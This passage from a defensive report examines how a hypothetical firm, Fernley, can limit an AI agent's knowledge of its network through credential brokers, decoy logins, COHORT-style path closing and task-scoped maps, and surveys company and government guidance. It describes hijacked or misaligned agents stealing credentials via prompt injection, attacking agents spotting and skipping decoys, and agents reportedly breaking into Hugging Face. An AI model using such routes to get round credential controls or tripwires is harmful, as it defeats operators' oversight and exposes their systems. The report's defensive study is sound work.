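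A hijacked agent could still look up Payroll and use the answer before anyone read the record. Fernley could prevent this by requiring a person to approve lookups of its most sensitive systems, but legitimate jobs would also wait for approval. A misaligned agent with more time could look up only entries that its tasks justified and save the answers.

### Naming a system without opening it

A credential broker lets Fernley keep Payroll on the map without giving the agent access to it. Many companies don't use one. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still handles secrets in improvised ways. Anthropic's earlier design ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its environment. Anthropic now keeps the credentials for custom tools in a vault outside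 that container. When Claude calls a tool, a separate program fetches the right credential and makes the request.

Anthropic also considered giving Claude credentials with narrower powers, but decided this wasn't enough. That approach relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited credential, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested a broker that restricts each credential to a task. A person first grants authority to an agent. When that agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the broker issues a new token that covers only that part, expires soon and works only for the second agent. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a language model. If someone cancels a token, the broker also stops accepting any tokens derived from it.

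The researchers ran 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked second agent that had inherited one broad credential could take all of them, but with the broker it could take an average of only 1.5. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, and each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

The figure of 1.5 follows almost directly from the set-up, since it is the average size of the jobs the researchers delegated. It shows that the broker enforced the limits, but not that anyone could set such tight limits for real work. An agent looking for the cause of a missing report may not know which actions it needs until it has tried a few. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that applies the same principles.

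Other tests support the narrower claim that an agent can use a credential without seeing it. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an agent named the service it wanted and completed a request that required a login, while the vault kept the reusable credential. The researchers ran the experiment in their own account with read-only requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype broker that runs on the agent's machine and a plan for testing it against prompt injection.

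Brokers don't seem to slow agents down much. When Anthropic separated the model from the container where its code runs, the median wait for a first response fell by about 60%, mainly because many sessions no longer had to wait for a container to start. None of these figures measures how many jobs fail because a permission was too narrow.

A broker also can't tell whether the agent is using a permitted system for the right purpose. Fernley's agent needs to read Stock and send email, so a hijacker could make it email the stock figures to a competitor. GitHub assumes that an agent without secrets can still cause trouble, such as flooding a project with pointless requests. It holds the agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, then has software check their type, number and content. Fernley could hold the report email too, and send it only to addresses on the managers' list.

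Fernley would also have to move the passwords that its own programs use. If the nightly report keeps its password in a file on Reports, an agent working there could read the file and bypass the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi also point out that a stolen token still works if the attacker can impersonate the agent it belongs to.

### Entries that no honest task uses

A decoy entry can reveal that somebody is misusing the map, though it doesn't make the map smaller. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector for fake tools that operators can add to an agent's list under names that suggest powerful access. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) applies the idea to a credential map. The software that runs the agent's tools reads the real credentials from the map, while the model sees only fakes. If the model reveals a fake, the operator gets a warning and nothing useful has leaked.

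*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested how much a decoy adds to ordinary security. Ghifiardi gave a small language model 20 attempts to copy records from a test service under each of three conditions. In the first, a page on the service leaked a working key, and the model took the records every time. In the second, Ghifiardi closed the leak, and the model never succeeded. In the third, he replaced the real key with a fake one. The model again never succeeded, but the service also detected it and cut it off in 19 of the 20 attempts.

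The decoy therefore detected attacks, but closing the leak would also have prevented any attack the decoy stopped. Its position also mattered, since in two earlier sessions a different model found the real key and ignored decoys placed elsewhere on the service. For Fernley, this suggests putting a fake login in the Payroll entry, where a hijacker would look, instead of adding a ninth system that the hijacker could skip. The report agent never needs to log in to Payroll, so the fake login shouldn't hinder its work.

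An agent doing legitimate work may also use a fake key. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, such an agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake one, preferred it and lost its access. We can't estimate from one case how often this would happen. The models had only 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, so a leading model might make this mistake less often. It might also be better at spotting decoys. Ghifiardi recommends responses that a company can easily reverse, such as the 15-minute block he used.

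More elaborate decoys have worked against web attacks. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites AgentSnare, which leaves clues that lead an attacking agent to a fake machine. Its developers reported that no attacker exploited the real target in three attempts at each of 15 benchmark tasks. But *Say Shibboleth* (2026) warns that attacking agents can recognise decoys, and cites work in which agents skipped machines they suspected were fake. The professional testers in the Tularosa experiment could hardly ever recognise decoys, even after a warning.

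A decoy doesn't help against an agent that misuses only the systems it uses for its job. If a hijacked agent sends the map to an outsider, the alarm sounds only when somebody tries the fake login. Fernley would still learn from a late alarm that the map had leaked, and could replace the real passwords.

### Using the map to close dangerous paths

Defenders can also use a map to find and remove the routes an intruder would take, as Dunagan and colleagues did with Heat-ray. An administrator had to judge Heat-ray's proposals. In *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), AI agents propose changes and test each one by repeating an attack.

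COHORT works on a copy of a network that runs real firewall, router and switch software. A program carries out a scripted attack on the copy. One agent studies the record of the attack, along with the network's topology and settings, and suggests a defence. A second agent turns the suggestion into commands, and a third reviews them and can send them back for correction. The program then repeats the same attack. The defence counts as a success if fewer attack steps work and the compromised machine can still contact another machine on the network and a website.

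Frydman and colleagues tried COHORT on three networks with four kinds of attack, using GPT-5.4 mini for all the agents.

| Set-up | Successful changes | Changes that passed both contact checks | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent doing everything | 10.7% | 92.0% | $0.09 |
| Separate agents, no corrections after review | 38.6% | 94.3% | $0.22 |
| Separate agents, with corrections | 46.7% | 88.0% | $0.47 |

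Many of the successful changes only hindered the attack. When the researchers combined successful changes on one network, the share of attack steps that worked fell by about 52 percentage points, levelling off by the fourth change.

Changes to individual machines, such as removing a user's permission to run a program, were the most reliable. The largest group of these succeeded 63.3% of the time. Filtering traffic at the network's firewalls and routers succeeded in only 5.8% of 139 attempts, often because the agents wrote a sensible rule but put it in the wrong place or order. COHORT had the topology but still needed to trace the attack's route through the network. An attack graph does this, so adding one might help.

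COHORT also offers indirect evidence about narrower maps. Each of its agents receives only the context for its role, and splitting the work this way accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement over the single agent. The narrower context clearly didn't ruin the agents' work, but the researchers changed the roles and the context together, so it may not have helped either.

The scripted attacker began with a foothold, a working login for one machine and the locations of sensitive files. COHORT therefore tested its defences against an intruder who already had part of a map. But unlike a hijacked agent, the attacker couldn't change its plan when a step failed.

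At Fernley, closing the dangerous paths means correcting the reporting account's rights and Dana's login habits. COHORT's checks might not detect when an agent has restricted too much. If the agent removed the reporting account's permission to read Stock, the machines could still contact one another and the web, but the nightly report would fail. Engineers review COHORT's changes before using them on a real network, and Fernley would need to do the same.

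The agent that looks for dangerous paths needs the full map, so anyone who hijacks the agent gets it too. Fernley could run that agent on an isolated copy of the network with no real logins and give the repair agent only the task map. The copy would need protection as well. During a routine run, COHORT came across a known weakness that lets software escape from its container.

### Fernley after each change

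The table applies each design separately to Fernley's full map with logins. It counts a system as one the agent can enter if the agent has a login or can use the system through the broker. The last column adds systems the agent could get into by taking over other accounts, with Fernley's two mistakes still unfixed unless the row lists a fix.

| Design | Systems the agent knows of | Systems it can enter | Systems within reach |
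|---|---|---|---|
| Full map with logins | All 8 | All 8 | All 8 |
| Task map, with logins for its systems | Reports, Orders, Stock, Mail | The same 4 | 7, all except Shop |
| Recorded lookups, without passwords | The same 4 at first, up to 8 by asking | The same 4 | 7, all except Shop |
| Full map with a broker | All 8 | The same 4 | The same 4 |
| Full map with logins and an extra decoy login | All 8 | All 8 | All 8 |
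| Full map with logins, dangerous paths closed | All 8 | All 8 | All 8 |
| Task map, lookups, broker, decoy and closed paths | The same 4 at first, up to 8 by asking | The same 4 | The same 4 |

The broker keeps the agent within four systems only if it limits the agent to the report's own queries and no usable password remains on Reports. Otherwise, the agent could take over Stock and then use Dana's account to reach Backup.

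Closing the paths makes no difference while the map contains eight working logins, because an agent with a password for Payroll doesn't need a path. Once Fernley removes the passwords from the map, closing the paths limits the agent, or an intruder who starts from Reports, to four systems.

### What companies and governments now advise

OpenAI removed the shared credential for its package service before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its later measures are broader. It is restricting outgoing connections from its research systems to approved destinations, and it no longer allows high-risk work to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. Separate controls around each sandbox and the wider group of machines enforce these limits, so one failure shouldn't open the whole network. OpenAI is also adding decoys as tripwires.

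Limiting the systems an agent can contact will usually limit how many it learns about, but OpenAI's list of infrastructure changes has no separate rule on what an agent may be told about the network.

Google comes closer to such a rule. It recommends that an agent's permissions adapt to each request, and that an agent filling in a form share only the information that suits the context. It also suggests a separate monitor to limit the data exposed. Google's example is about a user's personal information, but a company could apply the same principle to map entries.

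*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. It advises them to limit an agent's access to "sensitive information, systems, and tools" to what the task requires. This limits what an agent may know as well as what it may do, although the recommendation doesn't specify whether a network diagram counts as sensitive. The document also recommends that instructions state the scope of the task clearly, so it doesn't favour keeping agents ignorant in general. It tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the organisations' security, which is a reason not to rely on withholding the map.

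NIST's work on agent identity is mainly about who an agent is and what it may do. NIST argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on the subject. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST published the second post in its series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on keeping access tokens away from attackers. These guidelines would help protect a credential map but not a topology map.

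*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of a lasting agent identity. Developers can use both, with the identity showing which agent acted and the task determining what it was allowed to do. The task matters more for a map, because if Fernley tied the map to the agent's identity, the agent would get the same entries for every job.

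The clearest existing rules about who may know a network's layout, such as the UK NCSC's, were written for people and depend on their roles. A person's role may stay the same for years, but a manager could ask Fernley's agent to repair a report today and check the payroll tomorrow. Fernley would therefore have to decide for each task which map entries the agent needs.
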